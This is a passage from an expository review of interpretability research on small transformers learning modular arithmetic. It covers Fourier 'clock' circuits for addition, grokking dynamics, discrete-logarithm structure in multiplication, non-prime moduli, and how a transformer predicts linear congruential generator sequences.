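The map from the MLP to the scores is a matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, reproduce it almost entirely, leaving out less than 0.55% of its norm. The MLP therefore affects the scores almost entirely through ten numbers. If the network follows the procedure, these should be multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) for each key frequency. They were close to that, with 93.2% to 98.2% of the variance explained. For k = 14, the cosine number was 44.6 cos wa cos wb − 43.6 sin wa sin wb, close to the equal coefficients that the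 identity requires. Nanda and colleagues also fitted all 1.4 million scores (113 possible answers for each of 12,769 pairs) with five coefficients, one for each wave cos(w(a+b−c)), and explained 95% of the variance.

Most neurons in the MLP depend mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. Of these, 44 have k = 14 as their frequency, and the weights from those 44 to the scores contain almost nothing but the cosine and sine for k = 14. Largely separate groups of neurons therefore handle the five frequencies.

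Nanda and colleagues used ablations to test whether the model depends on all this. They replaced or deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss again.

| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons by their polynomials | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
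| Keep only the cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) parts of the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the MLP | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the model did worse than guessing. Deleting any one key frequency from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. The small improvements in the middle rows matter less because the model was already almost perfect, but they suggest that what lies outside the procedure is mostly noise.

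This is much stronger evidence than a periodic embedding. It shows that the answers depend on waves in *a* + *b*, at the output and one step before it. It gives less evidence about how the model multiplies the waves in *a* by the waves in *b*, and later work has revised that part of the account.

### Where the multiplication happens

Nanda and colleagues attributed some of the multiplication to the attention layer. A head multiplies its attention weights by the values it moves, and both depend on the inputs, so its output can contain products. In two of the four heads, the weights and values were waves of the same frequency, as the trigonometric identities require, with k = 35 in one head and k = 52 in the other. The other two heads had opposite attention patterns and almost the same values, so their weights added up to about one and the products cancelled. They seem to do little except make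 the embedded waves larger.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, give attention a smaller role. In the model they studied, a published transformer with trained attention that adds modulo 59, attention does little more than add the two embeddings. They build on an earlier finding by McCracken and colleagues that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately one wave in *a* plus one wave in *b*, with no products of the two. When they applied PCA to the inputs of all the neurons that share a frequency *w*, two components explained over 99% of the variance. The pairs (*a*, *b*) filled a disc, as they would if the coordinates were cos *wa* + cos *wb* and sin *wa* + sin *wb*.

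The neurons themselves can then do the multiplying. Suppose that a neuron receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a phase that shifts the wave. This sum equals

2 cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

and its square is

2 cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)].

Squaring a sum of waves thus creates a wave in *a* + *b*. The neurons here apply ReLU instead of squaring, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. But ReLU(*x*) equals (*x* + |*x*|)/2, and |*x*|, like *x*², has the same value for *x* and −*x*.

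He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested whether this part of ReLU is the one that matters. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with |x|, x² or x⁴, but fell to chance, about 4%, with *x* or x³, which change sign when *x* does. Each neuron's output wave also had twice the phase of its input wave, matching the 2φ in the formula.

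Some of the disagreement between the older and newer accounts comes from where the researchers measured. Nanda and colleagues fitted their polynomials to the neurons' outputs after the ReLU, while the newer claim concerns the neurons' inputs before it. A ReLU applied to a sum of two waves can look like a degree-two polynomial. The newer account also gives attention a smaller role, which is a real revision, although the models differ. That change is relevant to the dispute over "Clock" and "Pizza" models, which a later section covers.

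The factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) in the squared formula weakens the signal for some pairs. A paper by He and colleagues analyzes this effect in a network with squaring neurons that uses every frequency equally, with evenly spread phases. The network's scores have a peak at *a* + *b* and two false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, each half as high above the baseline as the correct one. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the correct peak is at 2 and the false ones are at 6 and 5. The correct answer still scores highest, and its lead grows as the weights get larger. The network therefore gives correct answers without computing the sum of cosines in the table above.

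### How widely the result holds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more models from different random starting weights, and these also added by rotation, each with its own three or four key frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else again lowered it. Models for the primes 53 and 109 gave similar results, as did two-layer models.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared a transformer with two networks that have no attention. In the transformer, five frequencies held 98.5% of the Fourier energy of the embeddings. One of the five was frequency zero, which is a constant, so only four were waves. In the other two networks, the top five held about 75%. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks also learn a few waves, with six to eight frequencies and weight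 matrices whose rank is twice the number of frequencies, as expected if each frequency needs one cosine and one sine. The method extends to longer sums too. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a transformer that adds three numbers modulo 23 and whose MLP outputs contain waves in x + y + z.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* calls sparse Fourier representations a universal property of models that have grokked modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had already found exceptions in models they trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. These models generalised, and waves at five to nine key frequencies explained 71% to 89% of the variance in their scores, but their embeddings were not sparse in the Fourier basis. The use of waves therefore seems to be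 more universal than sparsity.

### What happens during the delay

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the procedure, they could study when the model learns it. They turned their ablations into two measures and tracked them throughout training.

The restricted loss measures the model's error when its scores retain only a constant and the waves cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the five key frequencies. It is low when rotation alone gives good answers. The excluded loss measures the model's error on its training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed from the scores. It is low when the model can answer those pairs without rotation, presumably because it has memorised them.

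| Epochs (passes through the training data) | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400, "memorization" | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400, "circuit formation" | Starts to fall | Rises | Flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000, "cleanup" | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the ordinary losses barely changed, but the model gradually came to rely on rotation even for pairs it had already memorised. It still got unseen pairs wrong because the memorised part of the scores interfered. Accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply when weight decay removed that part, after the rotation procedure had already formed.

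These measures can be computed only after training, because they use the frequencies of the finished model. Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

They explain the delay as a competition between memorising and rotation. Memorising requires more weight with every additional training pair and rotation does not, so weight decay favours rotation once there are enough pairs. The experiments with different amounts of data fit this explanation well. With 10% or 20% of the pairs modulo 113, the model never generalised within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50% it generalised after a delay, and with 60% or more there was no delay. For the prime 401, where 30% means about 48,000 pairs, the model generalised immediately.

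The role of weight decay is less clear. Nanda and colleagues' models never grokked without it or some other form of regularisation. Dropout could replace it, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that optimiser instabilities can have a similar effect to weight decay in such runs.

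*Omnigrok* (2022) explains the delay by the size of the weights, without mentioning waves. When the weights are large, many settings fit the training data but fail on new data. A model reaches such a setting quickly and leaves it slowly, so it generalises late. The same explanation covers images, film reviews and molecules, where grokking was weaker. It seems compatible with Nanda and colleagues' account, in which the weights also shrink before the model generalises, but it doesn't explain what the generalising solution computes.

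A more recent study by He and colleagues found a slightly different sequence of stages. They trained their network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with weight decay. It also memorised first, but noisy versions of the waves were already growing as it did so. The network first learned pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, such as 4 + 9 and 9 + 4, and its accuracy on the other training pairs dropped to zero before it learned those as well. Then the loss on unseen pairs fell sharply while the weights were still growing, as weight decay reduced the weaker frequencies in each neuron. Weight decay became dominant only after about 10,000 steps, and then slowly completed the process. In Nanda and colleagues' model, the weights had been shrinking since the end of memorisation, so the exact sequence of stages depends on the set-up.

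### Why training produces waves

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct a network that answers every question correctly without any sparse Fourier structure. They then prove that another kind of solution is better in a particular sense.

The margin on a question is the score of the right answer minus the highest wrong score, and a network's margin is its smallest margin over all questions. Larger weights trivially increase the margin, so networks are compared at the same total weight size. By an earlier theorem, when training minimises the loss plus a penalty on the weights, the best networks approach the largest possible margin as the penalty shrinks to zero.

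Morwani and colleagues look at neurons that output (u_a + v_b)² w_c, where u_a and v_b are the weights for the two inputs and w_c is the weight for the answer *c*. They compute how much a neuron adds to the score of the right answer, relative to the average wrong one. The result is proportional to

Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over the frequencies j ≠ 0,

where û, v̂ and ŵ are the Fourier transforms of the three sets of weights. Each term is a product of three strengths, but the limit on weight size applies to the sum of their squares. If a neuron spreads its weights evenly over *n* frequencies, each strength shrinks by a factor of √n and each product by n√n. There are *n* products, so the total shrinks by √n. A neuron with two frequencies contributes only 71% as much as a neuron with one. In a network with the maximum margin, every neuron therefore has a single frequency.

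The proof assumes squaring neurons, training on all pairs and an unusual measure of weight size. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on weight size, the strongest frequency held about 90% of a typical neuron's power, so the prediction of one frequency per neuron still roughly held. But the theorem also requires every frequency to occur somewhere in the network, and Nanda and colleagues' transformer kept only five of 56. A shortage of neurons can't fully explain this, because the theorem needs at least 4(p−1) neurons, or 448 for p = 113, and the transformer has 512.

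A margin argument describes the best endpoint but doesn't show that training reaches it. Theories from 2024 and 2025 began to describe how training proceeds, though according to He and colleagues, two of these, by Tian and by Wang and Wang, cover only a simplified limit with very many neurons. Their own analysis follows single neurons that start from small random weights. At first, each neuron contains a mixture of all the frequencies. For each frequency, let D be twice the input phase minus the output phase. The neuron's component at that frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos D, while D moves towards zero. Larger input weights also make the output weights grow faster, and vice versa. The frequency that starts out strong and with D near zero outgrows the others, and the neuron ends up with only that one. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights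 determine which frequency remains.

Their calculation uses Fourier waves from the first line, so it can't explain why waves are the things that compete. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data. Fix a = 3 modulo 7. The right answer is then always *b* + 3, so the table that matches each *b* with its answer is a shift by three places. Every value of *a* gives another shift. When the weights are small, these tables determine the main part of the gradient. Shifting a wave by any number of places gives the same wave multiplied by a constant:

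e^(2πik(b+3)/7) = e^(2πi·3k/7) × e^(2πikb/7).

Waves of this form are the only patterns with that property for every shift. As a result, training acts on each frequency nearly independently. For each one, Wang and colleagues obtain equations of the form

growth of û = C × ŵ × (complex conjugate of v̂) − λ × û,

with similar equations for v̂ and ŵ. Here C is a positive constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. If all three strengths are small, their products are much smaller still, so the last term wins and the wave dies out. Above a certain size, the product wins and the wave grows faster and faster. Weight decay thus sets a threshold that a wave must pass early on.

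In two-layer networks trained with random labels on 10% of the training examples, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency. With no weight decay, the network memorised all the training examples and got 0% accuracy on unseen pairs. With a weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it learned the wrong labels and also generalised. With 0.0005 it generalised and forgot the wrong labels, and with 0.001 it failed to learn.

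Together, these results explain fairly well why single neurons end up with single waves, but not why a whole transformer keeps so few. He and colleagues' network used all 11 frequencies available modulo 23, and they found that, for a fixed number of neurons, using every frequency gave the right answer its largest lead. The difference may arise because all the neurons in a transformer read from the same embeddings, so it may be more efficient for them to share a few strong waves. The proofs cover networks without attention, and none of them derives the number five.

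## What changes when the task is multiplication?

The first researchers to look inside transformers trained on multiplication found a spectrum that looked nothing like the one for addition. This was surprising because multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding their discrete logarithms, so a model that can add by rotation should be able to multiply in the same way.

### Discrete logarithms

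Every prime *p* has at least one generator, a number whose powers leave every non-zero remainder modulo *p*. For example, 3 is a generator modulo 7, because 3⁰ to 3⁵ leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The next power, 3⁶, leaves 1 again. The discrete logarithm of *n* is the power to which the generator is raised to give *n* modulo *p*.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
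| log n | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 2 by 4 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms, 2 and 4. The sum is 6, which is 0 modulo 6, and the number with logarithm 0 is 1. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 2 × 4 = 8, which leaves 1 on division by 7. The logarithms wrap around at 6 rather than 7 because 3⁶ is 1 modulo 7. In general, log(ab) equals log a + log b modulo p − 1, and dividing means subtracting logarithms. Zero has no logarithm, since no power of the generator is zero, so a model has to handle it separately.

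Power and colleagues concluded that, because their networks read numbers as unrelated symbols, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo *p* is the same task as adding modulo *p* − 1 with the symbols renamed. A transformer that multiplies modulo 113 should therefore learn whatever it would learn for addition modulo 112. If it would use rotations for addition, the angles for multiplication should be proportional to the discrete logarithm of *n* instead of *n*.

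### A spectrum without peaks

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the input pairs for several operations modulo 97. The embeddings for addition had a few strong frequencies, as expected. For multiplication, all the frequencies were about equally strong, with larger cosine than sine components, and the output side of the model looked similar. They did not try to write down an algorithm for multiplication.

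A short calculation shows that rotation by logarithms would produce just such a flat spectrum. Take a single wave in the logarithm, χ(n) = e^(2πij·log n/(p−1)), with *j* between 1 and p − 2, and set χ(0) = 0. Up to a constant, its ordinary Fourier transform at frequency *k*/*p* is

G(k) = Σ χ(n) e^(−2πikn/p).

For *k* ≠ 0, write m = kn. As *n* runs through the non-zero remainders, so does *m*, and log n = log m − log k. Substituting gives

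G(k) = e^(−2πij·log k/(p−1)) × G(1).

The factor in front has length 1, so the wave has the same strength at every non-zero frequency. Modulo 7, for example, the pattern that is 1 for numbers with even logarithms and −1 for numbers with odd ones alternates when the numbers are in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. In ordinary order it is 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, and its power is the same at all six frequencies from 1/7 to 6/7.

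The larger cosines have at least two possible explanations. Furuta and colleagues' data included zero, and if zero's embedding is far from the others, it adds equally to every cosine and nothing to any sine, because sin 0 = 0. Alternatively, the model may use mostly even values of *j*. The logarithms of *n* and −*n* differ by (p − 1)/2, so a wave with even *j* has the same value at both and therefore consists only of cosines. The published spectra don't distinguish between these explanations.

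Furuta and colleagues also ran an experiment that fits the renaming argument well. They took a model trained on multiplication and retrained only its embeddings and output matrix on addition, with the rest frozen. The frozen middle made addition easier to learn, and a middle trained on addition also made multiplication easier. That makes sense if the middle of the model adds angles, whatever the angles stand for.

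Frozen embeddings, by contrast, did not transfer in either direction. Freezing alone can't explain this, because models with frozen random embeddings still learned both operations. The calculation above suggests why addition's embeddings are worse than random ones. They retain only a few ordinary frequencies, and each of those contains only a small part of any wave in the logarithm. But failed transfers are weak evidence of a different algorithm, because a middle trained on subtraction did not transfer even to subtraction.

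### Sorting the numbers by logarithm

In *Grokking Modular Polynomials*, Doshi, He and colleagues (2024) wrote down exact weights for a two-layer network that multiplies modulo *p*. Each neuron has a single wave in the logarithm of each input, and one extra neuron handles zero. They then trained a network of this kind, with 500 neurons and no attention, to multiply modulo 97. After it generalised, they sorted its weights by logarithm and found that individual neurons had become nearly periodic. They measured each neuron separately, so the result doesn't show whether the network as a whole uses few frequencies or many.

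*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) applied the same sorting to a transformer. The model has the same design and training settings as Nanda and colleagues' addition model, but it multiplies numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. It memorised its training pairs by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, almost exactly when the addition model did. Nguyen computed the spectrum once with the numbers in ordinary order and once with them in order of their discrete logarithms to base 3.

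| Measurement | Ordinary order | Order of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding spectrum | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Frequencies more than five times as strong as the median | 0 | 4 |
| MLP neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when one dominates. Since the inputs here did not include zero, it can't explain the flat spectrum in ordinary order. The activations of single neurons, plotted for every pair of inputs, also looked irregular before sorting. Sorting revealed diagonal stripes, as it would if the neurons responded to log *a* + log *b*.

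The four strong frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56, in cycles per 112 steps. Unlike 113, 112 has many divisors, so some of these waves repeat in fewer than 112 steps. The wave with frequency 8 repeats every 14 steps and depends only on the logarithm modulo 14. The wave with frequency 56 gives the logarithm's parity. These are therefore true residue features, but of log *n* rather than *n*. A number has an even logarithm exactly when it is a square modulo 113, so the frequency-56 wave separates squares from non-squares. A probe for squares modulo 113 should find this feature, which a probe for whether *n* is odd would miss.

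Nguyen concludes that the transformer multiplies by adding rotations in the logarithm. This is the most likely explanation. The measurements show that the waves are present in the embeddings and neurons, and the renaming argument makes it plausible that the model uses them as an addition model would. But Nguyen reports no ablation or patching. Removing the four frequencies and measuring how much performance fell would have tested the explanation directly. Nguyen also reports sparse spectra for ten primes between 59 and 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. About 80% of the models trained from different random starts at 113 showed the mechanism. Nguyen calls this universal but does not describe the remaining 20%.

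The paper also says that earlier work missed the structure because it used the ordinary Fourier transform. This is true of Furuta and colleagues, but Doshi and colleagues had already sorted by logarithm. The paper's new finding is that a transformer with trained attention does this with only a few frequencies.

### Choosing the coordinates

A flat spectrum can therefore mean that the model has no periodic structure, or that the researcher listed the numbers in the wrong order. There are so many possible orders that anyone free to search through them could make almost any set of vectors look periodic. Nguyen's result avoids this problem because the order comes from the task and not from the model's weights. The choice of generator doesn't affect sparsity, because changing it multiplies all the logarithms by a constant, which relabels the peaks without changing their heights.

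Some tasks need the numbers in a slightly different order. The expression ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1, so the useful order is by log(n + 1). In ordinary order, shifting the numbers by one mixes each frequency's cosine and sine but leaves its strength unchanged. Consistent with this, Furuta and colleagues' embeddings for this expression contained all the frequencies, as for multiplication, but also had sine components.

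For other tasks, no single ordering of the numbers is enough. Power and colleagues trained a network to compute *x*/*y* when *y* is odd and *x* − *y* when *y* is even, and it generalised. To do this by rotation, a network would need waves in both *x* and log *x*. When Furuta and colleagues trained one model on addition, subtraction and multiplication together, its embeddings combined a few strong peaks with cosines at every frequency. An analyst using only the ordinary Fourier transform would have explained the peaks and might have dismissed the rest as noise.

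Doshi and colleagues conjecture that networks can learn an operation if relabelling its inputs and output turns it into addition, that is, if it has the form h(g₁(a) + g₂(b)). Their experiments support this, but the boundary between operations that networks can and can't learn isn't sharp. The expression a² + ab + b² doesn't seem to have this form, and Furuta and colleagues' transformers failed to learn it from 30% of the pairs but succeeded with 80%.

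### Circles in one model and none in another

Unlike the Fourier transform, PCA finds the same directions whatever order the numbers are in. But the structure may be in a part of the model the researcher hasn't plotted.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) studies transformers that read a sequence of up to 32 examples of z = ax + by modulo 29 and predict *z* in each. The coefficients *a* and *b* are fixed within a sequence but don't appear in it, so the model has to work from the earlier examples. Suppose one example is x = 2, y = 3, z = 11 and the next inputs are x = 4 and y = 6. Both inputs have doubled, so the answer is 22, whatever *a* and *b* are. He, Doshi and colleagues call this shortcut ratio matching, and it requires multiplication and division modulo 29.

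He, Doshi and colleagues applied PCA to the embeddings of two-layer models and labelled the points with their logarithms to base 27. The numbers formed two circles in separate planes, one with the even logarithms in order and the other with the odd ones. The number 0 lay between the circles. This combines a parity axis with a circular pattern, much like the parity axis and square in the earlier PCA example, but here the axis separates even logarithms from odd ones. It therefore separates squares from non-squares, as frequency 56 does in Nguyen's model. They say they don't know why the model makes this split.

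The embeddings of four-layer models showed no such circles, yet these models did better at the task. After about ten examples, they were nearly perfect on coefficients they hadn't seen in training, because they could combine several examples, while the two-layer models still relied on ratio matching.

The circles had not disappeared from the deeper models altogether. When He, Doshi and colleagues applied PCA to the output of one attention head in the second layer, for every pair *x* and *y*, they found a circle made of smaller circles, arranged by the two logarithms. The two-layer models had a similar head in their first layer. In the deeper models, then, the first layer seems to help prepare a structure that the shallower ones already have in their embeddings. (The deeper models' embeddings might also contain weaker waves, outside the few components plotted.)

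The circles became ragged in models that had trained on too few pairs of coefficients and failed on new pairs. This shows only a correlation between clean circles and success, because He, Doshi and colleagues did not disable the heads that produce the circles.

### Numbers without an inverse

When the modulus isn't prime, logarithms no longer cover all the non-zero numbers. Modulo 6, no number times 4 gives 1, because every multiple of 4 leaves an even remainder. Multiplying by 4 also loses information, since 1 × 4 and 4 × 4 both give 4.

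Missing inverses are a problem for a well-known generalisation of the rotation procedure. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks use one procedure for any group, which is a set with an operation that can always be undone, such as addition modulo 113. In this procedure, the network replaces each element *a* with a matrix ρ(a) and multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b) to get ρ(ab). It then scores each possible answer *c* by the sum of the diagonal entries of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is largest when *c* = *ab*. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the wave from the previous section. In their main test, on permutations of five objects, scores of this form explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output, and removing the rest didn't change the loss. But the scoring step requires *c* to have an inverse, and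 4 has no inverse under multiplication modulo 6.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that the model divides the numbers into classes in which inverses do exist. Each class contains the numbers with the same greatest common divisor with the modulus. These are the classes modulo 6:

| Class | Greatest common divisor with 6 | Number that acts like 1 |
|---|---|---|
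| 1, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 | 6 | 0 |

In the second class, 4 × 2 = 2 and 4 × 4 = 4 modulo 6, so multiplying by 4 changes nothing. Chen and colleagues call 4 the local identity. Since 2 × 2 = 4, the number 2 is its own local inverse, and so is 4. To compute 5 × 2, their proposed mechanism works as follows:

1. The embeddings place 5 in the class {1, 5} and 2 in the class {2, 4}.
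2. The attention layer identifies the class of the product. Its divisor is the least common multiple of the two input divisors, 1 and 2, so the answer lies in {2, 4}.
3. The MLP combines the inputs into a representation of their product, which is 4.
4. The output matrix multiplies this product by the local inverse of each candidate in the class and checks for the local identity. Candidate 4 gives 4 × 4 = 4, which matches. Candidate 2 gives 4 × 2 = 2, which doesn't.

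In step 4, the model would do the check with waves. This class has only one non-constant wave, which is 1 at 4 and −1 at 2, so the candidates score 1 and −1.

Chen and colleagues looked for these steps in a one-layer transformer trained modulo 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, which gives eight classes. They sorted the embeddings by class and then by logarithm within each class, using several logarithms where needed, one for each prime involved. For the 80 numbers that share no factor with 165, eight of the 79 frequencies held 97% of the spectral energy. The embeddings of each class also took up fewer dimensions than those of an equally large random set of numbers.

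The evidence for routing comes from the attention maps. One head's attention weights changed in blocks that followed the class boundaries, while the other three heads had finer periodic patterns. For the last step, Chen and colleagues fitted the predicted scores to the model's actual scores. The fit explained 99.4% of the variance for the class {55, 110}, though this is a fairly easy test because there are only two candidates. For products within the largest class, it explained only 71.2%.

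Much of this evidence may fit a simpler description, in which the model multiplies modulo 3, 5 and 11 in parallel, treats zero separately in each, and never identifies a number's class as a separate step. This would work because, by the Chinese remainder theorem, a number modulo 165 is equivalent to its remainders modulo 3, 5 and 11, and multiplication works on each remainder separately. A number's class only records which of those remainders are zero. Chen and colleagues found that different classes reuse the same frequencies for the primes they share, and they themselves suggest that the network learns the primes separately and recombines them. The head with the block pattern is the best sign that routing also happens.

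Patching could help decide between the two descriptions. If the model processes the remainders separately, replacing only the part of its vectors that depends on the remainder modulo 11 should change the answer modulo 11 but not modulo 3 or 5, even when the new remainder is zero. Chen and colleagues ran no causal tests. They call their evidence "only correlational" and leave ablation and patching to future work.

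Their mechanism also works only for moduli that no square larger than 1 divides, which rules out 12. The numbers 2 and 10 both have greatest common divisor 2 with 12, but modulo 12, 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × 10 = 8 and 10 × 10 = 4. None of these products is 2 or 10, so neither number can act like 1 for the pair, and the output matrix has no local inverses to use. A transformer trained modulo 12 would need some other way to score 2 and 10 as answers.

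## How does a transformer predict a pseudo-random number sequence?

A pseudo-random number generator applies a fixed rule over and over to produce numbers that look random. In one of the simplest, the linear congruential generator, each number determines the next:

x(t+1) = (a·x(t) + c) mod m.

The modulus *m*, the multiplier *a* and the increment *c* stay the same throughout a sequence, and the first number, x(0), is the seed. In modular addition, every question follows the same rule, which the model can store in its weights. Here *a* and *c* change from one sequence to the next, so the model has to use the earlier numbers in the sequence to predict the next one.

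### Why the low bits repeat

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a seed of 0, the generator produces

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9,

and then starts again. The order looks irregular, but the binary digits (bits) of these numbers do not.

| Bit | Values over the 16 steps | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0101 0101 0101 0101 | 2 |
| Second | 0110 0110 0110 0110 | 4 |
| Third | 0001 1110 0001 1110 | 8 |
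| Highest | 0001 0000 1110 1111 | 16 |

This happens because 2, 4 and 8 divide 16. If 2ᵏ divides *m*, the remainder of x(t+1) modulo 2ᵏ depends only on the remainder of x(t). The lowest *k* bits therefore form a smaller generator with the same *a* and *c* but modulus 2ᵏ. It repeats every 2ᵏ steps, so numbers 2ᵏ steps apart in the sequence have the same lowest *k* bits. For example, 3, 7, 11 and 15 are four steps apart, and all end in 11 in binary.

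Jumping ahead also simplifies the higher bits. A jump of *r* steps equals one step of another linear congruential generator, with multiplier aʳ and increment c(1 + a + … + aʳ⁻¹). In the example, four steps give a multiplier of 625 and an increment of 468, which are 1 and 4 modulo 16. So each number is the number four places back plus 4, modulo 16.

The example visits all 16 numbers before repeating. By a theorem of Hull and Dobell, a generator does this exactly when *c* shares no factor with *m*, *a* − 1 is divisible by every prime factor of *m*, and *a* − 1 is also divisible by 4 if *m* is. The same reasoning applies to such full-period generators when the modulus has several prime factors. For example, if the modulus is 7776 = 2⁵ × 3⁵, numbers 6 steps apart agree modulo 2 and modulo 3, and numbers 9 steps apart agree modulo 9. Each remainder repeats with its own period, so a residue number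 system is a natural way to write such a sequence.

### One layer and one head

Tao and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on 100,000 sequences with modulus 2048. Each number was a single token. They tested it on full-period sequences with values of *a* and *c* that were not in the training data.

As described earlier, the first principal component of its embeddings separates even from odd numbers, and the next two separate the residue classes modulo 4. The embeddings of numbers 2ᵏ apart are similar, and they become more similar as *k* increases, so numbers that share more low bits have closer embeddings.

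The attention map has a matching pattern. When the model predicts the number at position *t*, the head attends most strongly to position *t* − 2ᵏ, where *k* is the largest value that keeps this position within the sequence, and second most strongly to *t* − 2ᵏ⁻¹. To predict the number at position 100, for instance, it attends mainly to positions 36 and 68. It also attends weakly to other positions, which appear as faint lines at multiples of smaller powers of two.

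Accuracy jumps at positions 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, where the head can first look back by the next power of two. Tao and colleagues converted the predictions to binary and found that the model got more bits right after each jump. The product of the 11 bits' accuracies exactly equals the overall accuracy. A model that predicted the lowest five bits correctly and guessed the other six would get the whole number right once in 64 attempts, which is why the overall accuracy curve rises in steps.

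They call this direct evidence that the model develops and uses binary representations, but the ladder alone doesn't show that. A program that repeated the number 2ᵏ places back would also get the lowest *k* bits right, without representing bits. The nested embeddings make the binary account more plausible, and two masking tests show more directly what the head's different positions contribute.

In the first test, Tao and colleagues restricted the head to the position with the highest attention weight, which is usually t − 2ᵏ. The model still got the lowest *k* bits right, but no longer the higher ones. In the second, they restricted the head to the top two positions, and the model copied the low bits better but remained poor at the higher ones. Copying the low bits is therefore partly separate from predicting the higher ones. The model can copy from one or two positions, but it needs the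 faint lines to predict the rest.

The MLP then turns what the head has collected into a single number. Tao and colleagues fixed *a* and *c*, ran the model from all 2,048 seeds, and recorded the MLP's neurons just before the model predicted the number at position 130. Only a few neurons were active for any one target. Each neuron's output, plotted against the target, spiked at regular intervals that differed between neurons. A neuron that spiked at every eighth number, for example, would respond to one residue class modulo 8.

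Each neuron alone raised the scores of a periodic set of numbers that included the right one. When the researchers added the contributions of more neurons, the sets overlapped at the right number and its score stood out. Nanda and colleagues' addition model also produces its answer by adding patterns with different periods, but its patterns are smooth waves rather than spikes.

### What happens to the higher bits?

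Tao and colleagues summarise the model's procedure in three steps: write the inputs as remainders, copy the low digits from a suitable distance back, and predict the higher digits from the simplified sequence. The evidence for the first two steps is good. The third step describes a result but not how the model computes it. The model could use a simple formula or a set of learned tendencies that happen to work.

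The arithmetic suggests one formula the model could have used. Let r = 2ᵏ⁻¹. Two successive jumps of *r* steps are related by

x(t) − x(t−r) = aʳ(x(t−r) − x(t−2r)) modulo m.

In a full-period sequence, the difference on the right is a multiple of 2ᵏ⁻¹. Since a − 1 is a multiple of 4 and each squaring of *a* adds at least one more factor of two, aʳ − 1 is a multiple of 2ᵏ⁺¹. Replacing aʳ by 1 therefore changes the result only by a multiple of 2²ᵏ. This gives

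x(t) = 2x(t − 2ᵏ⁻¹) − x(t − 2ᵏ) modulo 2²ᵏ.

In the modulus-16 example, this is exact when k = 2. The number after 0, 3, 2, 13 is 2×2 − 0 = 4, and the number after 3, 2, 13, 4 is 2×13 − 3 = 23, which is 7 modulo 16.

The head attends most to these two positions. From position 64 onwards, where *k* is at least 6, they determine all 11 bits of a number below 2048, whatever *a* and *c* are. Yet the model still predicted the higher bits poorly when it could read only those two positions. So it doesn't seem to use this formula, and the method it does use also depends on the faint lines.

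Small transformers do learn formulas of this kind in a related task. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained models on sequences modulo 127 in which each number is a fixed weighted sum of several earlier ones. In one of them, every number is the sum of the previous three. Subtracting the rule for one number from the rule for the next gives a shortcut,

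q(t) = 2q(t−1) − q(t−4),

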